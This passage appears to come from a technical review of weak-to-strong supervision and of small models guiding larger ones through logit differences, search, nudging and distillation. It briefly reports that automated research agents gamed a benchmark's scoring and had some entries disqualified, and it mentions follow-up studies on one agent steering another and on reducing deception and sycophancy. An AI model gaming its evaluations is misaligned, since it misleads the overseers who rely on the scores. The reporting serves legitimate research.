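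Reading hidden states also works easily between models of different sizes. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether the weak teacher's answer was correct from the teacher's last hidden state, instead of the student's. They used only the labels that the network rated most likely to be correct. On five multiple-choice datasets, an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters taught one with 13 billion. The student's average accuracy was 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% with the filtered labels and 81.2% with correct labels.

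The filter thus raised the share of the gap closed from about 12% to 96%, though these figures are not comparable with the agents' PGRs. It also needs correct labels from a related dataset, which the agents did not have, and it works less well when the task format changes, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

The filter passes the student only a decision about which examples to use, so it doesn't need the translation that a vector from the smaller model would.

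### Tests beyond the chat data

The agents had developed their methods on the chat data. The researchers then applied two of these methods to maths and coding, retuning only the settings. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human-tuned figure. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding. Wen and colleagues blame its heavy reliance on the strong student's untuned predictions, which were much weaker on coding than on maths.

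A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system, had a similar problem. The gain on a held-out test of chat helpfulness was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify the method as the EM posterior, which had scored 0.78 on the original chat test. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

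The margins from Sonnet's base model were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited the model's judgments poorly, because they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B and did not let it reason first. This explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it.

In both failures, the strong model's predictions before tuning were too poor for the method to use. This makes a high PGR harder to interpret, because the score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the weak teacher and how much from the strong model's existing knowledge. If the strong model already leans towards the right answers, making it more consistent will help, but people supervising a model beyond their own understanding couldn't easily tell whether it leans that way.

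The 0.97 is probably also somewhat inflated. The agents could submit unlimited predictions and see the PGR each time, so, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the test set in effect became a validation set. The best of many attempts will be partly due to luck. The agents also gamed the scoring in ways the researchers had not predicted, although Anthropic disqualified the entries it detected. The maths and coding results are more informative than the chat score, because the researchers chose the methods before testing them on those tasks.

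Two later studies build on this work to investigate different questions. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, recreated the set-up to test whether one research agent could persuade another to pursue an unproductive line of work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents train models to reduce ten problems such as deception and sycophancy.

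The second study dealt with the weakness in scoring, though it did not test weak-to-strong supervision. For each problem, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on that benchmark in all ten cases. Chen and colleagues also found that optimising against a single benchmark did not produce a method that generalised. The weak-to-strong agents had optimised on chat data alone, which may help explain why their methods transferred unevenly.

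## Adding a small model's logit difference while the large model writes

A strong model can be guided by adding to its logits the difference between the logits of two small models, one tuned and one untuned. Unlike training on weak labels, this doesn't change the strong model's weights.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) derived this method from reinforcement learning in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* and called it emulated fine-tuning. Soon afterwards, Liu and colleagues published the same formula as proxy-tuning, which they took from an earlier technique for controlling attributes of text such as toxicity.

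### Reading a tuned model as a reward

Besides rewarding good answers, RLHF usually penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point. For a prompt x and an answer y, training looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, averaged over answers sampled from π, and π_ref is the model before tuning. The KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and is zero if they are the same. β sets the size of the penalty for this divergence.

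The best possible model has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, substitute it into the objective, which becomes

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the KL term depends on π, and the objective is highest when that term is zero, so the best π is π*. Ideal tuning therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If β is 1 and one answer's reward is 2 points above another's, tuning multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by e², as adding 2 to a logit does.

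The same formula also works backwards, from a tuned model to a reward:

r(x, y)/β = log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer has the higher reward. The rest is the implicit reward. An answer that tuning made four times as likely has an implicit reward of log 4, or about 1.4, and one that tuning made half as likely has an implicit reward of about −0.7.

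Nobody has to have used reinforcement learning for this to apply. Any tuned model equals its untuned version multiplied by the ratio between the two, which is true by definition. That makes the idea very general, but it also means that the algebra gives no reason to expect one model's implicit reward to suit another model. Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless take the ratio from a small pair and apply it to a large base model:

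π_guided(y|x) ∝ π_large(y|x) · π_small tuned(y|x) / π_small untuned(y|x)

This would give exactly the large tuned model if the small and large models had both been tuned by ideal training with the same reward and the same β. Real training is not ideal, and models of different sizes may learn somewhat different things from it, so whether the small pair's reward is close enough has to be tested by experiment.

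### From whole answers to single tokens

Nobody can add up a sum over every possible answer. Mitchell and colleagues therefore apply the ratio to one token at a time and make the probabilities add up to 1 at each step. In logits, the multiplication and division become addition and subtraction:

guided logits = large base logits + small tuned logits − small untuned logits

The per-token rule is a greedy approximation. An exact calculation would also include the reward from each token's possible continuations. Because the rule leaves that out, it may raise the probability of a token that looks good now but leads to a poor answer. The rule would be exact if the large base model and the small untuned model were the same.

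Suppose again that only three tokens are possible:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Small tuned logits | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Small untuned logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit difference (tuned − untuned) | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Guided logits | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Large model's probability before guidance | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Large model's probability after guidance | 11% | 84% | 4% |

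Tuning moved the small model from A towards B, and adding the same shift to the large model's logits moves it in the same direction. The two untuned models have identical logits in this example, so the guided model has the same probabilities as the small tuned model, and its larger size makes no difference.

Now suppose the large model learned more in pretraining and has logits of 1, 1 and 3 for A, B and C. The guided logits become 0, 3 and 3, which gives B and C about 49% each. The small tuned model alone would have given C only 4%. C keeps its high logit from the large model because the logit difference between the two small models is zero for C.

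Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model answers with a place but gets the city wrong. The large base model gives the right city a higher probability than the wrong one, but also gives his year of birth a high probability because it hasn't been trained to answer questions. Adding the small pair's logit difference makes places more likely relative to years, and the large model's own probabilities then put the right city ahead of the wrong one.

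### What pretraining and tuning each contribute

Mitchell and colleagues used the formula to vary model size separately for pretraining and tuning. They guided a large base model with a small pair of base and tuned models, which is called up-scaling, and also did the reverse, called down-scaling, by guiding a small base model with a large pair. Down-scaling has little practical use, since anyone who can do it already has the large tuned model, but it isolates what tuning adds at a larger size.

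They tested three model families, Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, on 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. GPT-4 judged how many factual errors each answer contained and how likely it was to satisfy a critical user. They set the small tuned model's score to 0 and the large tuned model's to 1, so their scale works like PGR.

Up-scaling achieved nearly 70% of the possible improvement in factuality, with more modest gains in helpfulness. Down-scaling mainly improved helpfulness. This fits the idea that a model's factual knowledge comes mostly from pretraining. It also suggests that tuning a large model improves its helpfulness in ways that a pair of small models can't fully reproduce.

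The factuality result depends on GPT-4's labels for whether each answer contains an error. On 100 answers, these labels matched those of paid annotators only 61% of the time. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements more carefully and found GPT-4's label correct in 77% of them, which is reassuring but still leaves the labels quite noisy.

Since the implicit reward is just a number added during generation, a developer can also mix several. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7B model (7 billion parameters) only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness, then combined their implicit rewards:

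r = λ · r_helpful + (1 − λ) · r_harmless

Changing λ moved the replies smoothly between the two aims without retraining. With the same two rewards, a 70B base model gave a better trade-off than a 7B one.

### How much of the gap proxy-tuning closes

Liu and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmarks, using the 7B chat and base versions of Llama 2 to guide the 70B base version. They report that guidance closed an average of 88.1% of the gap between the 70B base model and Meta's 70B chat model.

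PGR instead measures how far the large model surpassed its 7B guide. Liu and colleagues do not report PGR, so the last column was calculated for this report from their published scores, as were the individual percentages for gap closed.

| Test | Untuned 70B | 7B chat | Guided 70B | 70B chat | Gap closed | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM (maths word problems) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 31% |
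| AlpacaFarm (open-ended instructions) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 70% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | Not meaningful |
| ToxiGen (toxic replies, lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | Undefined |

PGR breaks down in the last two rows because the 70B chat model did no better than the 7B one. The open-ended TruthfulQA result also lifts the average gap closed. With that row capped at 100%, the average of the column falls from about 87% to 83%. (The scores in the table are rounded, which may be why they don't quite give the published 88.1%.)

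The two measures differ most where the untuned model hardly attempts the task. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 compared each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. The untuned 70B model won 3.7% of these comparisons because it struggled to address the instructions, while the 7B chat model won 82.5% by itself. Combining the two models raised that by 5.5 points, out of a possible 7.9.

On open-ended TruthfulQA, which consists of misleading questions about common misconceptions, the guided model's answers were truthful 92.3% of the time, against 85.8% for the 70B chat model, and only slightly less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary tuning may damage some of a model's knowledge, which guidance through logits leaves intact. But the 70B chat model was ahead by 9 points on the multiple-choice version, which doesn't fit this explanation well. The guided model's advantage in open-ended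 answers may have more to do with wording, such as rejecting false premises more often.

Guidance changes the wording a lot. Among the tokens whose probability rose most on TruthfulQA were "There", as in "There is no scientific", and "common", as in "is a common myth". On the maths problems, the probability of the chosen token rose by an average of 0.131 on the left side of an equation, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right, where it writes the result. These measurements come from the 13B model, but they are consistent with the view that chat tuning mainly affects style and the approach to a problem.

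A developer can also multiply the logit difference by a strength α before adding it. When Liu and colleagues raised α from 0.2 to 2, truthfulness kept increasing, but the answers were most informative at 0.4. They suspect that stronger guidance makes the model decline to answer more often.

### When the small expert does as well alone

The same formula can transfer tuning for a particular task or subject. Liu and colleagues trained 7B models on trivia questions and maths problems, and for programming they used Code Llama Python, a 7B model that had received extensive further training on code. The 70B results were as follows, again with PGR calculated from the published scores:

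| Task | 7B expert | Guided 70B | Directly tuned 70B | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 95% |
| GSM, after training on similar problems | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 49% |
| CodexEval (writing Python functions) | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 9% |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | −21% |

The method suits trivia very well because the large model has already learned more facts than the small one, and the small expert mainly needs to supply the expected answer format. Format also transferred reliably in maths. The training examples put the final answer after four hash marks, and more than 99.7% of the guided models' solutions did the same, although only the small expert had learned this convention.

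On code, the guided 70B model barely beat the 7B expert on one test and lost to it on the other. A guided 13B model lost to the expert on both. To see why, group the formula differently:

guided logits = small expert's logits + (large base logits − small base logits)

On this reading, the small expert is the starting point, and the large model adds whatever it gained from pretraining at a larger size. Liu and colleagues suggest that this general knowledge doesn't help a model that has already specialised in a subject. The guided 70B model still beat the untuned one on both tests, so the method would have looked useful if judged only by the gap-closed measure.

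### Vocabulary, access and speed

The large and small models must share a vocabulary, but they don't have to belong to the same family. The method also needs the large model's scores for the full vocabulary at every step, which companies that sell access to a model often don't provide.

Liu and colleagues tried to work around this with GPT-3.5. OpenAI's interface gave log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written reply, so they limited the test to multiple-choice questions about recent news, with A, B, C and D as the possible answers. They made the expert by further training Llama 2 7B on articles retrieved for those questions, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding its logit difference then raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

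The gain is small, and the hand-picked articles made the task easier than usual. But both small models were far less accurate than GPT-3.5, so the difference between two weaker models can apparently improve a stronger one.

Liu and colleagues found that proxy-tuning took about 2.4 times as long as a directly tuned model at 13B and 1.5 times as long at 70B when the three models took turns on the same hardware. The slowdown was smaller at 70B because the two 7B models add proportionately less work as the main model grows. Running all three at once on separate processors brought the time close to normal in a pilot test, but required extra hardware. A developer could also avoid the slowdown by training the large model on the same signal and then running it alone.

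Mitchell and colleagues reduced the delay with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and a larger one checks them. The small chat model writes a block of tokens. The large base model and the small untuned model then each process the whole block in one pass, which gives the guided probabilities at every position. The software keeps the tokens before the first one the guided model would have chosen differently, replaces that one, and starts a new block.

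The final text is identical to what slower token-by-token generation would produce. With Llama 2 7B chat guiding the 70B base model, the speed rose nearly 2.5-fold on the Reddit questions, from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second. That was faster than the 70B chat model's normal speed of 9.3, although speculative decoding could speed up that model too.

The trick works because the guided model and the small chat model would choose the same token at most positions. In one reply about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, they differed sharply in only a few places, including the number of calories. Liu and colleagues similarly found that guidance changed the large base model's most likely token at only 13.5% of positions in maths and 24.6% on ToxiGen, so guidance at every step may be unnecessary.

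### Choosing between longer passages

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also uses the implicit reward, but to choose between passages that the large model writes on its own. Its algorithm, chunk-level beam search, has three settings: the number of drafts it keeps (W), the number of continuations it tries for each draft (K), and the number of tokens in each continuation (L).

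1. Start with W empty drafts.
2. For each draft, have the large model write K different continuations of L tokens.
3. Score each of the W × K extended drafts from its beginning, using log π_small tuned − log π_small untuned.
4. Keep the W drafts with the highest scores and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every remaining draft is complete, then return the one with the highest score.

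Suppose one draft has a log probability of −40 under the small tuned model and −46 under the untuned one, while another has −35 and −36. The score is the difference, which measures how much tuning raised the text's log probability. The first draft scores 6 and the second scores 1, so the algorithm ranks the first higher, even though the second is more likely under both small models.

An ordinary reward model scores only complete answers, so it is awkward to use partway through one. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it can be computed at any point. Zhou and colleagues also show that, if the small model was tuned ideally, the running total tracks the expected reward of the finished answer. That estimate is based on the small tuned model writing the rest, but in practice the large model does.

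If W is 1 and L covers the entire answer, the algorithm is the same as best-of-N sampling, which writes N complete answers and picks one. Shorter continuations let it drop a bad draft early. Because the large model writes every candidate, the text stays reasonably close to what it would normally produce.

Only text passes between the models, so they can have different vocabularies, and the large model's probabilities can remain hidden. The main drawback is that the large model has to generate extra text. With W and K both set to 4, it produces 16 continuations for each stretch of text.

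The first experiments used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to guide models as large as Llama 3 8B. When summarising Reddit posts, the search clearly beat both best-of-N and emulated fine-tuning and came close to direct tuning. When making film reviews more positive, emulated fine-tuning did better than the search once the researchers had chosen its best strength. Zhou and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends on single words, such as "love" in place of "hate", while a good summary depends on longer passages.

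Small models also guided larger models that were already good at following instructions. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. After correction for length, guidance raised Llama 3 70B Instruct's win rate from 34.4% to 37.9%, and raised that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older OpenAI model, from 16.0% to 20.1%. The small models' own win rates were only about 10%.

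This is a harder test than proxy-tuning's main experiments, because the strong models already outperformed the weak models guiding them. Best-of-N with the same number of samples gave little or no improvement, and emulated fine-tuning, where the models' vocabularies were compatible, mostly scored between the weak and strong models. The evidence is still based on a judge's preferences, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the search would help on tasks with a correct answer.

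### Letting a small model write the opening

A small model can also guide a large one by starting the answer. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, kept the first 100 tokens of good answers to more than 700 prompts. Base models did not assign these openings especially high probability compared with their own, but when the models continued from these openings, the complete answers scored well. Each further token of a good answer also became easier for the base model to predict, and the improvement was largest near the beginning.

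Their method, Weak-to-Strong Decoding, has a small aligned model draft the answer while the large base model checks how likely it finds each drafted token. The large model takes over at the first point where the geometric mean of its last w probabilities reaches a threshold γ:

(P₁ × P₂ × … × P_w)^(1/w) ≥ γ

By default, the window w is 6 tokens and the threshold γ is 0.8. If five of the six tokens have a probability of 0.9 and the other has 0.5, the geometric mean is about 0.82 and the large model takes over. If the other token has a probability of only 0.3, the mean is about 0.75 and the small model keeps writing, normally for no more than 512 tokens.

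Song and colleagues tuned a 3B Llama model on about 31,000 prompts to write these drafts. Its drafts raised the Llama 3.1 70B base model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 2.5% to 23.7%. The best alternative they tried for this model, a prompt with carefully chosen examples, reached 9.8%. Each token took 0.84 to 1.03 times as long as with the base model alone.

The large model's contribution to this improvement is less clear. The main comparison doesn't include the 3B model on its own, so it can't show whether the large model outperformed it. A stricter threshold, which leaves more of the answer to the small model, also improved the chat score considerably. In 57 of 100 sampled answers, the switch between models came only after the draft had begun a detailed answer.

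Maths results depended much more on the model that finished the answer. Llama 3.1 70B went from 82.3% to 82.5% on GSM8K (called GSM above). When the 3B model, which scores 77.3%, drafted openings for a 2B Gemma model, the Gemma model rose only from 33.6% to 39.1%. A good opening evidently transfers very little mathematical ability. The openings didn't lower maths scores here either, whereas the chat tuning that produced the 3B drafter had lowered that model's own maths and coding scores.

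Liu and colleagues found, however, that applying proxy-tuning only to the first few tokens had limited effect, because the base model tended to repeat itself endlessly afterwards. The longer drafts and the confidence check probably help avoid this.

### Stepping in where the large model is unsure

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses a small chat model throughout the answer, but only where the large base model is uncertain. When the base model's most likely next token has a probability below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4, the chat model supplies the next word. The base model then continues until it is uncertain again.

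They arrived at this rule by comparing base models with their chat versions and marking the positions where the chat model's top token was not among the base model's top three. With Llama 2 on maths problems, a threshold of 0.5 would catch more than 80% of these positions while affecting only 11% of all tokens. At the marked positions in maths, the 70B chat model's top token was among the 7B chat model's top three 83% of the time. For the smaller OLMo models the figure was only 38%, so a small chat model is not always a good substitute for a larger one.

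In one example, a few words from the small model changed the large model's answer. The problem was to work out how many of 43 students who tried out for a basketball team were not called back, given that 26 were. The 70B base model immediately gave the wrong answer, 21. With nudging, the small model contributed a friendly opening and later the words "So, let's", after which the base model worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 17.

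Across 11 tests, the nudged Llama 2 70B model averaged 57.9%, compared with 42.5% for the 7B chat model and 56.7% for the 70B chat model. Nudging compared well partly because the large chat models did poorly on some problems. When a problem described people either flipping or not flipping a coin, these models tended to reply that the chance of tails was 50%, although the description determined the answer. With Gemma 2, nudging scored 70.3%, below the large chat model's 74.4%.

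Fei and colleagues also compared nudging with proxy-tuning on a smaller sample. Nudging averaged 58.0% with Llama 2, against 53.2% for proxy-tuning, and 70.9% against 61.2% with Gemma 2. Nudging took 286 seconds on 100 maths problems, while proxy-tuning took 5,330. The difference in speed is exaggerated, because both methods sent requests to models that did not reuse earlier computation, which greatly slows a method that makes a request for every token. The 1.5-fold slowdown that Liu and colleagues measured at 70B is a better guide to proxy-tuning's speed. Nudging also works between models with different vocabularies, because it passes on whole words.

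Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, also select the uncertain positions, but they adjust the large model's probabilities there instead of inserting words. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H = −(sum of p(v) · log p(v) over all tokens v)

Entropy is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. The method changes the model's probabilities only when entropy is above a threshold. It then multiplies the probability of each leading candidate token by exp(β · V), where V is a prediction of how good the answer will be if that token comes next.

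V comes from a separate model trained to predict reward, not from a pair of tuned and untuned models. In the main experiments, this value model was as large as the model it guided, so the results are mostly evidence about when to intervene and only indirect evidence about whether a weak model can provide the guidance.

Hu and colleagues got the best results when they steered 20% to 80% of tokens. Steering more brought no further improvement and sometimes made the answers worse. Selecting tokens by entropy worked better than selecting them at random, by position in the answer or by attention patterns. Steering only the early tokens worked fairly well for making the model refuse harmful requests but not for making it helpful, which suggests that a good opening matters more for some behaviours than for others.

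They also tested smaller value models, using a 4B model to guide Qwen3 models of 8B and 14B, and a 3B model to guide Llama 3.1 8B. They report that guidance still worked and that the best share of tokens to steer was often even lower. The reward model that scored the answers was not fully independent, because it came from the same series as the one that supplied the training signal, but a further check with GPT-4o gave similar relative results.

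A base model's uncertainty is only a rough sign of where it needs guidance. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens can still have large effects on what follows. If the base model is confident in a false claim or a harmful reply, neither their method nor nudging will guide it, whereas proxy-tuning would still add the small pair's logit difference.

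## Training the logit difference into the stronger model

A developer can train the large model to behave as the guided model would. This takes more computation at the start, but the small models no longer have to run every time the large one generates text.

### Matching the small model's change on existing answers

Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, tuned a small model and then trained a large one to change in the same way. The signal is the small pair's implicit reward, which is the second log ratio below. For each answer y in a fixed dataset, training reduces

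L = (1/|y|) · [γ · log(π_large / π_large start) − log(π_small tuned / π_small untuned)]²

Each π is the probability that a model gives the whole answer, |y| is the answer's length in tokens, and π_large start is the large model before this training.

The loss is zero when the large model's log ratio equals the small pair's log ratio divided by γ. If tuning made the small model twice as likely to give an answer, then with γ at 1 the large model should also become twice as likely to give it. With γ at 0.1, which Zhu and colleagues chose for a dialogue experiment, the large model should become 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely to give it. The large model often can't reach such a target because no probability can exceed 1, but it will move much further than the small model did.

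In the main test, a 1.5B Qwen2 model guided a 7B one. The researchers tuned the small model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. This raised the small model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests scored by a judge model, only from 2.4% to 4.0%. Transferring the change DPO made to the small model raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate from 39.7% to 49.6%, while applying DPO directly to the 7B model gave 39.3%. The 7B model's average on five knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed.

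When Zhu and colleagues started from a 7B base model that they had taught to follow instructions, DPO reached 10.7% and the transfer 29.0%. It is odd for a shortcut to beat the full method by this much. Their DPO runs may have been poorly tuned, since they report trouble with its settings. A γ below 1 also exaggerates the small model's change, which ordinary DPO doesn't do. They acknowledge that they can't explain the amplification, and they tested only one model family.

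### Writing training text with the small pair

In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), the small pair writes new training text. Text from the tuned small model alone would include many of its weaknesses, so the method samples each token according to a contrast:

score = log π_tuned − (1 − α) · log π_untuned

With α at 1, this is ordinary sampling from the tuned model. Lower values favour tokens that tuning made more likely. A filter first removes any token whose probability under the tuned model is far below that of the top choice, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be large by chance. In tests with 3B models, the text scored fairly high on a separate reward model for α up to 0.5 and much lower beyond that.

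The strong model first learns to imitate this text. In a second stage, it answers the same prompts itself, and DPO trains it to prefer the small pair's answers to its own, without any check that they are better. The small pair's answer should have the higher implicit reward, but that reward also comes from the small pair. If the strong model's answer is better, this stage trains it toward the worse one.

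The experiments used 3B models to guide a 7B Qwen2.5 model and an 8B Llama 3 model. The strong models' scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard rose by about 16.5% on average. Both benchmarks measure a judge's preferences, so they provide little evidence about tasks with a correct answer.

### Scoring text that the student writes

A student that trains only on other models' text gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the text and a teacher score every token. But if the teacher is small, a student that learns to match its probabilities also learns the teacher's limitations.

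Two studies from July 2026 therefore replaced the teacher's probabilities with a difference between two small models. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, the method (W2S-OPD) builds a target for each token from three frozen models:

π_target ∝ π_base · (π⁺ / π⁻)^α

Here π_base is a copy of the student from before training, π⁺ is the better small model (the positive model) and π⁻ is the worse one (the negative model). The formula is proxy-tuning with an adjustable strength, α.

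To see what α does, take the earlier example in which the large model's logits for A, B and C were 1, 1 and 3 and the logit difference was −1, +2 and 0:

| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 25% | 69% |
| 1 | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 88% | 12% |

When α is 0, the target is the student's own starting distribution, so the student has nothing to learn. When α is very high, the target puts nearly all its probability on the token with the largest log ratio, and the student's starting distribution has almost no effect. In the experiments, students trained with a low α scored below those trained with ordinary on-policy distillation, and scores on most benchmarks fell again when α was too high. The main runs used an α of 1 for maths and 0.75 for code.

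One training step works as follows:

1. The student writes answers to a batch of problems.
2. The frozen copy and the two small models read each answer and compute their logits at every position.
3. The software combines the logits into the target and keeps the target's 32 most likely tokens.
4. An optimiser adjusts the student's weights to reduce the KL divergence from the student to the target, averaged over the text. This mainly penalises the student for favouring tokens that the target makes unlikely.

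The next step uses fresh answers from the updated student. After 100 steps, the student runs alone.

The student was Qwen3-8B with its long "thinking" mode turned off. The researchers tried three contrasts, and report average accuracy on four sets of competition maths problems and three coding tests:

| Positive and negative models | Positive model alone: maths / code | Student after training: maths / code |
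|---|---|---|
| 4B after and before reinforcement learning | 48.8 / 61.5 | 51.8 / 60.9 |
| 4B and 0.6B, neither given extra training | 14.9 / 54.8 | 23.0 / 58.8 |
| 4B with a correct and a wrong hint | 14.9 / 54.8 | 18.4 / 58.7 |

The student began at 17.0 on maths and 57.6 on code. The large maths gain in the first row came from a 4B model that was already far better than the student. Ordinary on-policy distillation from that model reached 46.5 on maths. Using the logit difference instead added 5.3 points, which put the student above its teacher. On code, the student stayed slightly below the teacher.

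The pair of untuned models is a stricter test because both are weaker than the student. The gain was 6.0 points on maths, nearly half of it from one of the four problem sets, and 1.2 on code. Both models in the hint experiment are also weaker than the student, but the correct hint comes from a reference solution, so the experiment doesn't test the case where nobody knows the answer.

Each step took 1,043 seconds on two B200 GPUs, so the full run took about 29 hours. Ordinary on-policy distillation took 868 seconds per step. The extra models add only 20% because generating the student's responses takes most of the time. These figures exclude the small model's reinforcement learning, which ran for 500 steps on maths and 300 on code. The researchers did not run reinforcement learning on the 8B model, so the results don't show how much of the benefit of that training this method achieved.

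### Improving a student that is already better

Feng and colleagues tested that comparison, and also used students that were already better than both small models. Their method, Direct-OPD, scores each token by the change that reinforcement learning made in the small model:

r(token) = log π_after(token) − log π_before(token)

Suppose a student has a 30% chance of stopping to check its work at some point in a solution. Reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability of checking at such points from 10% to 20%. Training the student to imitate the small model would lower its probability to 20%. Training it on the logit difference instead doubles the weight on checking and slightly reduces the weight on everything else, which raises the student's probability to about 49%.

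The student can therefore do more checking than either small model, and its checking can also be better because it still uses its own knowledge. The small pair only has to process the student's text so far and show how reinforcement learning would have changed the next token, without solving the problem itself.

Training maximises the total of these scores minus a penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π_start), for moving away from the student's starting point. In the idealised version, the best student is

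π* ∝ π_start · (π_after / π_before)^(1/β)

This is the W2S-OPD target with α equal to 1/β, though W2S-OPD applies it token by token. Feng and colleagues call their penalty weight α, so a higher α means weaker guidance in their work. In practice, Direct-OPD uses only the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position and credits each token with its immediate score, ignoring its effect on later tokens.

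The main small pair consists of R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, the same model after reinforcement learning. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and the scores are percentages averaged over 32 attempts per problem:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before reinforcement learning | 28.5 | 24.0 |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 51.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before → after transfer | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
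| R1-Distill-7B, before → after transfer | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, before → after transfer | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

The 7B and 4B students scored higher than both small models before training and still improved. When R1-Distill-7B instead imitated JustRL-1.5B directly, its AIME 2024 score fell to roughly 50%. A second small pair had a much better final model, which scored 72.5%, but the pair raised Qwen3-1.7B only to 59.0%. The method transfers the difference between the two small models, so a strong teacher does not necessarily bring the student up to its own level.

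Each transfer took about 4 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Feng and colleagues cite a project that achieved a similar score by running reinforcement learning directly on Qwen3-1.7B for at least a week on 32 A100s. The transfer used far less compute, but its total excludes the compute someone else had already used to train the small model.

The paper's own comparison includes the time spent training the small model. A run of 1,500 reinforcement learning steps on 32 A100s took about 160 hours for the 1.5B model and 320 hours for the 7B model. Training the small model and then transferring the change gave the 7B model a better AIME 2025 score than training it directly for the same number of steps, in about half the time. With a 1.7B and a 4B Qwen3 model, the transfer matched direct training. The saving in training time is therefore closer to twofold for the first student, and is much larger when a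 developer reuses the same small pair for several students.

Two measurements support the idea that the student picks up a change in approach and does the detailed work itself. The W2S-OPD study classified the 1% of tokens that the reinforcement learning contrast favoured most. Planning made up 15.7% of these tokens, compared with 8.6% of all tokens, and carrying out calculations and other steps made up 24.0%, compared with 40.7% of all tokens. Feng and colleagues found that the Qwen3 students' scores rose even though the students' most likely tokens overlapped relatively little with the small teacher's throughout training.

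### Weakening the student to create the contrast

In October 2026, Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Weaken to Strengthen*, dispensed with the separate small pair. They damage a copy of the student, then use the original as the positive model and the damaged copy as the negative one. With their default setting, the target is

π_target ∝ π_original · (π_original / π_damaged)^(1/2)

If the original gives one of two tokens a probability of 60% and the damaged copy gives it 40%, the student's target is about 69%. The student moves further in the direction from the damaged copy to the original.

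One way to damage the copy is to round its weights to 3 bits, which leaves seven possible values within each group of 128 weights. The other, called pruning, sets the smallest weights in each group to zero. The original model then writes four answers to each of 3,200 problems. Both frozen models score the text once, and the student trains on the stored scores for 200 steps. The method doesn't use known correct answers or an outside model.

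Across five models and five maths and coding tests, rounding raised average accuracy by 4.0 points and pruning by 5.5. Much of this came from Qwen3.5-4B, and without it the average gains drop to about 2.1 points for rounding and 3.5 for pruning. Pruning raised its score on problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) from 57.7% to 70.5%. Qwen3.5-4B had started well below the older Qwen3-4B on code, and its answers became shorter after training, so some of its gain may come from finishing more answers within the length limit.

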